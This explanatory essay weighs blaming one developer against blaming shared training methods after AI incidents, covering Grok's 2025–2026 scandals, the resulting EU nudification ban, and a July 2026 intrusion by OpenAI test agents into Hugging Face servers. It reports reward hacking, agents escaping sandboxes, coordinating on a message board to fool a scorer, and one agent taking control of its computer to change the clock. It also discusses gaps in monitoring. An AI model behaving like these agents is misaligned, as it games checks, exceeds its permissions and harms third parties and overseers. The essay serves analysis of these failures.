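# Blaming one developer or the whole industry's training methods after an AI incident

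## Two ways to read an AI incident

When an AI model does harm or escapes its test environment, some people take the *firm-specific reading* and conclude that the developer (a company that trains AI models, or "lab") was careless. Others take the *shared-method reading* and conclude that something is wrong with a training method every leading developer uses, so the incident could have happened first at another developer. The choice between these readings became pressing in July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets.

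Choosing the wrong explanation does harm either way. If people blame one firm for a fault common to the industry, rival developers have little reason to change anything, governments have little reason to make them, and the fault remains. If people blame the industry's training methods for one firm's carelessness, that firm escapes some of the blame and its competitors spend money on precautions they did not need.

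### How developers train a model

Developers build a leading language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a training program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and has it guess each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After every batch of guesses, the program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that came next in the text a little more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at following instructions.

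The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters towards behaviour that scores well. The score may be based on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer, then uses that prediction as the score. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes a set of tests. Practitioners call these scores verifiable rewards.

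Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Two pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. One common training scheme makes each step of the passing attempts more probable, in proportion to their margin of 0.75 over the average, and each step of the failed attempts less probable, in proportion to their shortfall of 0.25. Because the check covers only the end result, the adjustment strengthens everything the model did on the way to a pass, whether that was sound reasoning, a pointless habit or a cheat.

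Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, describes a pointless habit of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use. Reward hacking is cheating by getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two examples. In one, about a decade old, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. In the other, which is recent, a model asked to recreate a software package found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, used it to reach the original package, copied that into its submission and received a high reward.

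Alexander argues that training on tasks gives a model something like goals. A model fresh from pretraining imitates text, and if it imitates a decent person, it will mostly act decently. Task training adds a drive to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that succeeded before, and to gain abilities that help with tasks in general. "Goal" may not be the right word, but it is harder to dispute that reinforcement learning can strengthen cheating. OpenAI found in its records that searches for hidden files and attempts to probe the limits of tools became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible for the July intrusion. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, had suspected some weeks earlier that the connection with training was the key to what went wrong.

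Most leading developers share this outline of pretraining, human feedback and long reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but they differ in the details. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists four places where a developer's own choices can make a model more likely to fail: the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt (instructions the developer supplies with every use) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Developers also choose whether to penalise bad intentions that show up in a model's written reasoning. Doing so can teach the model to hide them, and after the July intrusion Beth Barnes of METR, which evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI credit for not penalising them.

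Much of the disagreement about the July intrusion depends on whether people take "the method" to mean the outline or the details. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) collects the main positions. Fiora Starlight blamed OpenAI, arguing that trouble with three of its models (GPT-4o, o3 and the one behind the intrusion) came from the same habit. OpenAI, on this account, kept adding training tasks and optimisation pressure until the surface behaviour looked right, with too little care for the values underneath. Starlight contrasted this with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had put more work into those values and had produced no warning of that size. Alexander called this view controversial and reported that more people thought all the labs were about equally reckless and OpenAI was unlucky to be first. Starlight compared only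 two firms and admitted to paying little attention to Google's Gemini or the Chinese models.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, questioned whether the intrusion proved that current techniques for aligning models (making them act as their developers intend) do not work, as many people who blame the industry's shared methods had concluded. He suspected that OpenAI had never applied those techniques to some of the models involved. An incident is evidence against a method only if the developer was using it. Shlegeris added, however, that he would not be very surprised if models with the full training did similar things.

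### Training faults and containment faults

A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that carries out a model's actions, such as editing a file or running code, while restricting their effect on anything outside. Sandboxes, which developers use in training and testing, make it possible to distinguish two kinds of fault. A *training fault* is a harmful tendency that a model acquired from its developer's training. A *containment fault* is a missing or broken barrier, such as a leaky sandbox or an absent monitor, that let a harmful tendency do damage.

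Commentators on the incidents of summer 2026 tended to pick one of these readings. Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, told Axios in *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) that the incidents reflected "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026) that better infrastructure would not be enough as models improved, and that the training pipeline itself needed fixing, which nobody knew how to do. These positions are compatible, because a developer can have poor security and also a dangerous model.

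It is easy to hear "containment" as one firm's sloppiness and "training" as everybody's problem, but where the fault lay and how many firms share it are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

- **A training fault at one firm.** GPT-5.1's calculator habit looks like an accident of OpenAI's own tasks and scoring.
- **A training fault that many firms share.** Reward hacking is the obvious candidate. OpenAI describes it as present in current leading models generally, and Anthropic's Claude models have cheated on coding problems.
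- **A containment fault at one firm.** Some months before the July intrusion, Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, was looking around a misconfigured machine and came upon the answer key to a test it was taking, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. Whoever set up that machine could have prevented it.
- **A containment fault that many firms share.** Several developers may hire the same outside company to run their tests, and if its test environment has a hole, each of them has the hole.

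A single incident can fit more than one of these categories. Ezell and colleagues treat incidents as the product of a chain of causes, an approach they take from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. One of their cases is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, which made the model flatter its users. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. That combination was a training fault specific to OpenAI, but any developer that trains on user approval rewards agreement to some degree, because users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's checks before release also failed to stop the update. OpenAI's account of the July intrusion describes a similar mixture of causes, including reward hacking and the absence of monitors that the company ran elsewhere but not on those tests.

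When an incident results from both the industry's training methods and a flaw in one firm's safeguards, repairing the safeguards protects that firm. It doesn't remove the same tendency from a rival's model, whose safeguards may have different flaws.

### The argument about warning shots

The worry about blaming one firm runs as follows:

1. A model does harm or escapes its limits at one developer.
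2. The press, the public and officials put this down to that developer.
3. Rival developers say that they are more careful.
4. Regulators deal with the developer in question.
5. The training method that all of them use stays as it was.

None of the steps follows automatically from the one before. A rival may search its own records and report finding the same thing, which makes step 3 hard to sustain. Legislators who are angry at one company usually write laws for a whole category of companies. Step 5 can happen without step 4 if a new rule binds every developer but covers only sandboxes and monitors.

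People concerned about AI risk have argued for years about related questions concerning warning shots, which are incidents that do limited harm and could alert people to a larger danger. The essayist Gwern doubts there will be any, arguing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can look like a warning to one person and a minor, easily patched bug to another.

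The best-known pessimist is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he argued that if governments responded sensibly to warnings, COVID-19, which killed millions, should have led them to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He considered this an easier problem than AI because few researchers do such work and little money depends on it, while AI has enormous commercial forces behind it and the case for catastrophe is more abstract. Campaigners had nonetheless achieved "approximately nothing" on gain-of-function research. Soares had some sympathy with the reply that advisers who care about such risks will be more senior by the time of the next shock, but he still doubted that sane advisers make much difference.

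Soares was attacking faith in governments, and his post does not discuss blaming a single firm. Some of the replies come closer to that subject. One commenter listed threats that governments did act on, among them the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug and asteroids, and suggested that a response depends on factors such as how sudden the harm is, whether it could affect the decision-makers personally, and whether they have a workable option and a good political story. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than anything on the list, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. Another commenter thought a warning shot might lead the leading labs to slow down or put more into safety without any change of policy. Step 3 of the argument rules that out, but whether rivals behave as that step assumes is an empirical question.

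Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky came closer to the shared-method point in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to particular wires, a leaking coolant line and the pure oxygen in the cabin. AI developers, they write, cannot do the equivalent, and instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. They compare the field to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realising that mercury is the poison and that they should stop using it too. An alchemist in that position could easily blame the colleague's weak mind instead. The comparison understates what developers can find out, since OpenAI's August 2026 report traces how several bad habits grew during training. But the report relies on records of what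 models wrote and did rather than an understanding of their inner workings.

A more recent LessWrong post, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), lists eight conditions for an effective warning shot, one of which is that people see AI as the cause. In the post's example of misplaced blame, armed robots put down a crowd in a wealthy democracy, and the public might hold the robots' manufacturer and the police department responsible and overlook the AI development "upstream" of both. This is the same mechanism as in the five steps, except that the blame falls on a user or supplier instead of one developer among several.

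The most direct challenge comes from lc (2022), a pseudonymous writer on the same forum. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, lc argued that COVID was the wrong comparison because nobody could pin it on a company, and that the right one was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That accident is not conclusively known to have killed anyone, but according to lc it let activists get nuclear power regulated until new American plants were no longer economical. In lc's view, a culprit gives the public somebody to be angry with, and politicians then compete to punish the whole industry. If lc is right, step 2 leads away from step 5, because blaming one firm results in rules for the whole industry.

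Three Mile Island cannot fully explain the decline of American nuclear power, since utilities had begun to cancel reactor orders in the mid-1970s. Replies to lc raised other objections. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, thought a warning shot could as easily make matters worse as better and that the title was too confident. A commenter called Bucky agreed that a large disaster would bring strong regulation but doubted that a small one would, and expected small ones. Another pointed out that the rules after Three Mile Island covered civilian power but not nuclear weapons, so the AI equivalent might be a ban on ordinary people buying powerful chips while the big labs carried on. Donald Hobson imagined experts disputing the cause of a disaster for a year, by which time it is no longer news and nobody knows whose AI did it.

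Other explanations of inaction do not involve blame. In *The Lemoine Effect*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people dismiss the first instance of a danger as minor and later instances as old news. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that past warnings failed because experts could not agree at the time on what was happening. An industry that carries on unchanged after an incident is therefore weak evidence for the five-step argument. Better evidence would be cases in which people first blamed one firm, then changed their minds and acted differently.

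### How people assign causes

Harold Kelley's 1967 covariation model is a standard account in social psychology of what might change people's minds. Kelley proposed that people assign causes roughly as a statistician would, by asking what an effect varies with. They use three kinds of information. When a woman laughs at a comedian, *consensus* is whether other people laugh at him too, *distinctiveness* is whether she laughs at few other comedians, and *consistency* is whether she laughs at him every time. If all three are high, observers attribute her laughter to the comedian. If she always laughs at him but also laughs at every other act, and nobody else laughs, they attribute it to her. If she has laughed at him only once, they look for something unusual about that evening.

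The same scheme applies to an AI incident if a developer takes the place of the woman and a training method takes the place of the comedian. Consensus is then whether other developers that use the method get the same behaviour. Distinctiveness is whether this developer has trouble only with models trained this way or with most things it does. Consistency is whether the behaviour recurs across training runs. Starlight's case against OpenAI fits the scheme exactly, because it rests on repeated trouble at one firm and, as far as Starlight could see, nothing comparable at another.

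Consensus separates the two readings, and there are reasons to expect people to handle it badly. In experiments Leslie McArthur published in 1972, information about how other people behaved changed participants' explanations much less than information about distinctiveness or consistency did. Consensus information is also hard to get for AI models. Everyone in a theatre can hear who is laughing, but a developer's test records are private, and an observer who has heard of no other cases may assume that consensus is low.

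Kelley also described how people discount one possible cause when they can see another that would be enough to produce the effect. That is reasonable if either cause would be enough alone. But an intrusion by an AI model usually needs both a model inclined to go out of bounds and a barrier that fails to stop it. Finding the flaw in the sandbox is likely to feel like a full explanation, but it gives no reason to think better of the model.

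### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much a second developer's records could matter. The two readings start at even odds. A second developer that searches its records would find the same behaviour with probability 0.6 if the method is at fault, and 0.1 if the first developer is. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these probabilities. If the search finds the behaviour, the odds that the method is at fault become 0.6 to 0.1, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6/7. If an honest search finds nothing, the odds become 0.4 to 0.9, or 4 to 9.

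| What the other developers report (illustrative) | Odds, shared method to single firm | Probability of the shared-method reading |
|---|---|---|
| One searches and finds the behaviour | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| One searches honestly and finds nothing | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| None searches | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two search independently, one finds it | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| Two search independently, both find it | 36 to 1 | 97% |

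A developer that does not search supplies no evidence, however confidently it says that its own models are safe. A developer that searches but might conceal a problem supplies less evidence than one that would report it. Suppose it would hide a problem half the time and announce a clean result instead. It would then announce a clean result with probability 0.7 if the method is at fault and 0.95 if the first firm was, so the announcement would lower the probability of the shared-method reading only from 50% to 42%.

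The result also depends on how common the behaviour would be if the method were sound. If that figure is 0.3 instead of 0.1, finding the behaviour raises the probability of the shared-method reading to only 67%. A vague description of "the same behaviour" weakens the evidence in this way, because almost any developer can find some instance of a model cheating on something.

It also matters which fault the second developer has found. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure about a week after OpenAI's. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026) treated the two incidents as the same failure. A commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal and business analysis, distinguished them because OpenAI's model had exploited an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's had used access that somebody left open by mistake. That difference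 is evidence against a shared containment fault, but the developers may still share a training fault, since in both cases a model pursued its assigned task into a real company's systems.

The 97% for two finds holds only if they are independent, and they may not be if the developers share a contractor. Anthropic conducted its review with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, reported that Irregular would not disclose whether the same breach had affected other developers. Suppose two developers used the same contractor's test, and its scenario led models to mistake real computers for part of the exercise. Both developers would probably find intrusions in their records whichever reading was right. The second report would then add almost no evidence to the first, and the probability of the shared-method reading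 would stay near 86% at best. If the scenario alone could also explain the first find, 86% would be too high.

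## Grok in 2025 and 2026: blame on one company and a rule for all

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, caused two scandals in about six months. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and around the turn of 2026 people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both times, most critics blamed xAI rather than the industry's training methods, but the images led the European Union to pass a rule for every provider of such systems.

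### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly and users should notice a difference. Within days the chatbot, which publicly answers posts on X, was praising Adolf Hitler, as AP News' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025) reported. It also called itself "MechaHitler". In its first statement, xAI said it was removing the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok published it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

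xAI gave a fuller explanation on 12 July. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's usual ones. They stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. xAI singled out lines that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so an extremist post could draw an extremist reply. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. It maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

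Musk gave a different account the same day. In a message reproduced by Maginative, an AI news site, he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt without success because "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The company had blamed its instructions to the model, while Musk described a fault in its training. Both accounts can be true, because instructions bring out what a model can already produce, and a model trained on much of the internet has been trained on plenty of Nazi propaganda.

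The posts came after the update, which supports the company's account. But the dates are xAI's own, and because it switched off the bot and changed several things at once, it is unclear which change stopped the posts. Similar problems then appeared in Grok 4, which xAI launched that week. Willison reproduced a note of 15 July in which xAI explained that when a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the meme from the week before and answered "MechaHitler". When a user asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said about the subject. xAI changed the prompts again. The outdated instructions cannot explain these answers directly, although the meme existed only because of the first incident.

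### Criticism from rival developers

Safety researchers at two rivals publicly criticized xAI in mid-July, mostly over its general practices. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to launch Grok 4 without documenting any safety testing (Fortune, 2025). Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint, saying that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek customarily publish system cards, which describe how a developer evaluated a model for safety, according to Futurism. Barak also thought that Grok's new "companion mode" amplified the worst problems of emotional dependence on chatbots, and joked that even DeepSeek's R1 at least sometimes requires a jailbreak (a trick to get round a model's restrictions).

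These rivals were describing their own companies as more careful, which is step 3 of the argument about warning shots. They had some grounds to do so, but their employers had also fallen short. OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, and Google's safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro came months late, according to *OpenAI & Anthropic Researchers Criticize XAI Safety Culture*. Marks acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had their own problems with releases. Fortune also cited an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that no major developer was adequately managing the risks of advanced models.

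As far as is publicly known, no rival reported checking its own models for the weakness behind Grok's posts or changing them as a result. Some may have checked without reporting it, since developers commonly test for hate speech before a release. But outsiders cannot learn from a system card how a rival's model would have behaved with Grok's instructions.

### What the firm-specific reading got right and left out

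The case for blaming xAI was strong. xAI wrote the instructions, and no other company's chatbot received them. Grok had caused similar trouble in May 2025, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had no comparable public incident that July. In Kelley's terms, consensus was low and the trouble kept recurring at one firm.

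The comparison with other chatbots is weaker than it looks, however, because Grok posts many of its replies where millions of people can see them, while its competitors mostly answer in private, where a vile reply may never become public. An experiment could give several developers' models the same instructions and extremist posts, then count the antisemitic replies. Without it, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the instructions.

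Developers across the industry train their chatbots to follow a system prompt, because businesses want to give a model a role and a tone, but the same training makes the chatbots follow bad instructions too. In 2023 Ameet Deshpande and colleagues assigned personas to ChatGPT through its system instructions and found that some of them made its output up to six times as toxic. Developers have since trained their models to resist more, probably with varying success. xAI deserves the blame for the instructions it gave Grok, but its rivals could not assume that their own models were immune.

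### The images of early 2026

In late December 2025, xAI gave Grok a feature that let users type a request under any photo on X and get back a realistic altered version. Within days people were using it to undress women and girls in photos, and they made thousands of sexual images in two days in early January, according to *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, an article in The Next Web.

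xAI could not blame a faulty update this time, because the feature was doing what users asked. Musk put the responsibility on them, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as somebody who uploaded it. The company then tightened access in stages. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and later announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Neither step closed the gap completely. CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy* mentioned reports that the feature still partly worked in several European cities, and BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* cited Politico's finding that the changes did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant.

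The episode is closer to a failure of safeguards than to a failure of training. Any model that edits photographs realistically can probably produce such images unless its developer prevents it, and xAI had put one on a huge social network without adequate safeguards. Its rivals' safeguards were also imperfect. In December 2025, WIRED reporters found that simple requests could get Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to redraw clothed women in bikinis. Specialised "nudification" apps, made to undress people in photographs, had existed for years.

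Officials first targeted xAI and X. On 5 January a European Commission spokesman called the images illegal and disgusting, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission “takes very seriously” sexual ‘deepfakes’ of minors*. Ursula von der Leyen warned, "If they don't act, we will" (Jochecová, 2026, *EU Commission President criticises X over spread of sexualised AI deepfakes*). The Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, and later in January it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*, the investigation concerns whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok in the EU. France, Germany and the United Kingdom began their own inquiries, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, according to The Next Web.

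### How far Grok prompted the EU ban

Some politicians wanted more than a case against X. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group that supported a ban, pointed out that the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how such content spreads on platforms. That law does not forbid anyone from offering the tool that makes the content. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists forbidden practices, but nudification was not among them.

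The order of events is the best evidence that Grok changed this. On 19 November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant chiefly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists the main changes, which do not include a ban on nudification. After the backlash over Grok, 57 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were calling for one by 15 January 2026, according to *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (MLex, 2026). The Parliament's press briefing for a debate that month, *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (European Parliament, 2026), explicitly ties the debate to the reports about Grok.

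A ban was still uncertain. The MEPs in charge of the file left it out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Parliament in January that the Commission was considering a ban, according to European Newsroom. She later answered a written question by pointing to existing laws. On 11 March, however, the Commission confirmed in a letter to an MEP that existing law did not ban systems capable of generating such images. The Next Web says this admission gave the amendment its political impetus. It also reports that France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had pressed for a ban, and that Germany and Slovakia had joined a threat to block the whole package without one. National governments adopted a position that included a ban on 13 March, and two parliamentary committees did so on 18 March (Niestadt, 2026,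 *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The legislators' formal reasons are more general. In the recitals that justify the ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they cite the widespread use of such systems and the proliferation of nudification applications, but don't name Grok or xAI. The committees gave much the same grounds for their amendment in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026). The culture committee referred to "recent developments", which is a little closer to the scandal, but it also complained that the Commission had missed its deadline for reviewing the list of forbidden practices.

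Laws seldom name a company, so the omission is weak evidence against Grok's influence. The documents suggest that the scandal made it urgent to ban something that was already a problem. Parliament was already considering a law amending the AI Act, so supporters could add a few paragraphs to it instead of persuading the Commission to propose a new one. The November proposal already included central EU supervision of AI built into very large platforms, even though that provision looks as if it was written with Grok in mind.

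### What the ban covers

The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, shows their intimate parts or shows them in sexually explicit activity. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not offer a system in the EU that is intended to produce such material. It also may not offer a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces the material without significant technical modification.

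The law also restricts "deployers", the AI Act's term for those who use a system for anything but purely personal, non-professional purposes. Much of what private individuals do with these tools is therefore left to criminal law.

| Case | Provider of the system | Deployer who makes the material |
|---|---|---|
| App intended to undress people without their consent | Banned | Banned |
| General image tool that readily does it and lacks adequate safeguards | Banned | Banned |
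| General image tool with adequate safeguards, which a deployer gets round | Allowed, with a duty to correct reported misuse | Banned |
| Realistic edit of an adult into a bikini, intimate parts covered | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Chatbot that praises Hitler | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |

In January, X restricted images that put real people into revealing clothing, such as bikinis. But the ban on intimate material applies to such images only if they expose intimate parts or show sexual activity.

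The ban applies to every provider, including those that nobody had accused, but it prohibits a use rather than a method of training. The legislators mention training data and "refusal training" only as possible safeguards, alongside filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, and state that companies may keep developing the underlying capability. Two developers could train identical models, and only the one that omitted the safeguards would break the law. This approach is sensible for this harm because a good enough filter can stop an image before anyone sees it, but it would do nothing about a model's tendency to cheat or to break into other computers.

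The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Enforcement is still at an early stage. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 MEPs had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, and the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The Commission has also begun to question Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach users through their platforms, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began.

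## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

Critics had little reason to look beyond xAI when assigning blame for Grok's scandals. Blame for the intrusion at Hugging Face a year later is harder to assign, because OpenAI's records contain evidence for blaming either the company or the industry's training methods. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings and did not act on them, and its training appears to have strengthened the behaviour that caused the damage.

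### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a public set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names a program and a weakness in it, which the model has to use to retrieve a piece of hidden data, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to find out the most the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that work through a task by themselves on a computer), each in its own sandbox and meant to have no contact with the others. Most of the agents that caused trouble were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

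On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note asking for help on a message board where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR and Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gave one another assignments, set deadlines and developed rules for delaying a risky plan. Some agreed to ruin their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn about the test.

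The agents did not need to break into Hugging Face to cheat. Within about four hours they had a way to produce the flag for any task, which Greenblatt (2026) calls a "universal cheat". But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of those that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

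According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code between 11 and 13 July. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and on 21 July it disclosed its part in the attack.

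### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days over three visits. It chose the dates they could cover, agreed on seven questions with them and kept the right to remove anything not already public. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals they point out, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

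The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the analysis. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their count of messages is therefore more reliable than their explanation of the agents' motives.

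The 700 agents were copies of two models and were reading the same board, so they do not amount to 700 independent findings. Most agents never reached the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000, at the low end of "tens of thousands", the 1,200 that reached it were 6%. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Nobody knows how many would have attacked another company without encouragement from the others.

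Under the agreement, the investigators were not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had handled the warnings. These exclusions are the most important limit for the question of blame. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI therefore supplied almost all the evidence on these points, including the evidence against it.

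### The evidence of carelessness

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents sent so much traffic through a shared internal service that it failed. OpenAI then opened a security investigation, closed the holes it had found and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day. The leaders who handled the July failure had not understood that agents were communicating or why it mattered.

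OpenAI published two accounts of these lapses on 26 August. It accepts in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but writes in the technical report that they "could have".

OpenAI's failure to monitor these tests is at least as damaging. It already had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests. When it later tried its current monitor on the records, it concluded that the monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

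The test gave the agents a reason to look for a workaround. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was thus more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a previously solved one. ExploitGym's creators had warned that 30% to 40% of the tasks might be impossible to solve in the intended way. If they were right, OpenAI's models must have reached some of their earlier correct answers in an unintended way, which a scorer that checked only the flag would not have detected.

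OpenAI had given these agents no safe way to give up on an impossible task, whereas a person could say it was impossible and stop. It had also given some of them very large reasoning budgets, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to end up on the board.

The most serious allegation is that OpenAI's leaders knew about a gap in monitoring and accepted it. On 29 September The New York Times reported that two employees had warned top executives, months before the intrusion, that nobody was properly monitoring tests of the newest models. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the part of the story reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper had seen the messages.

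In OpenAI's defence, the agents got out through software flaws that nobody had known about, and even a careful company can miss those. But OpenAI was deliberately running thousands of capable hacking agents, and it should have expected them to find such flaws. After the repairs of early July, it also knew that they had already done so once.

### The evidence of a training fault

After the intrusion, OpenAI searched the records of the training runs that had produced the research model. It found cases in which training had rewarded an agent for exceeding its limits, in addition to the increase in searches for hidden files and the probing of tools. In one case, an agent had to publish a post showing a certain time on a mock social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time there. The attempt scored well, and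 training strengthened the behaviour.

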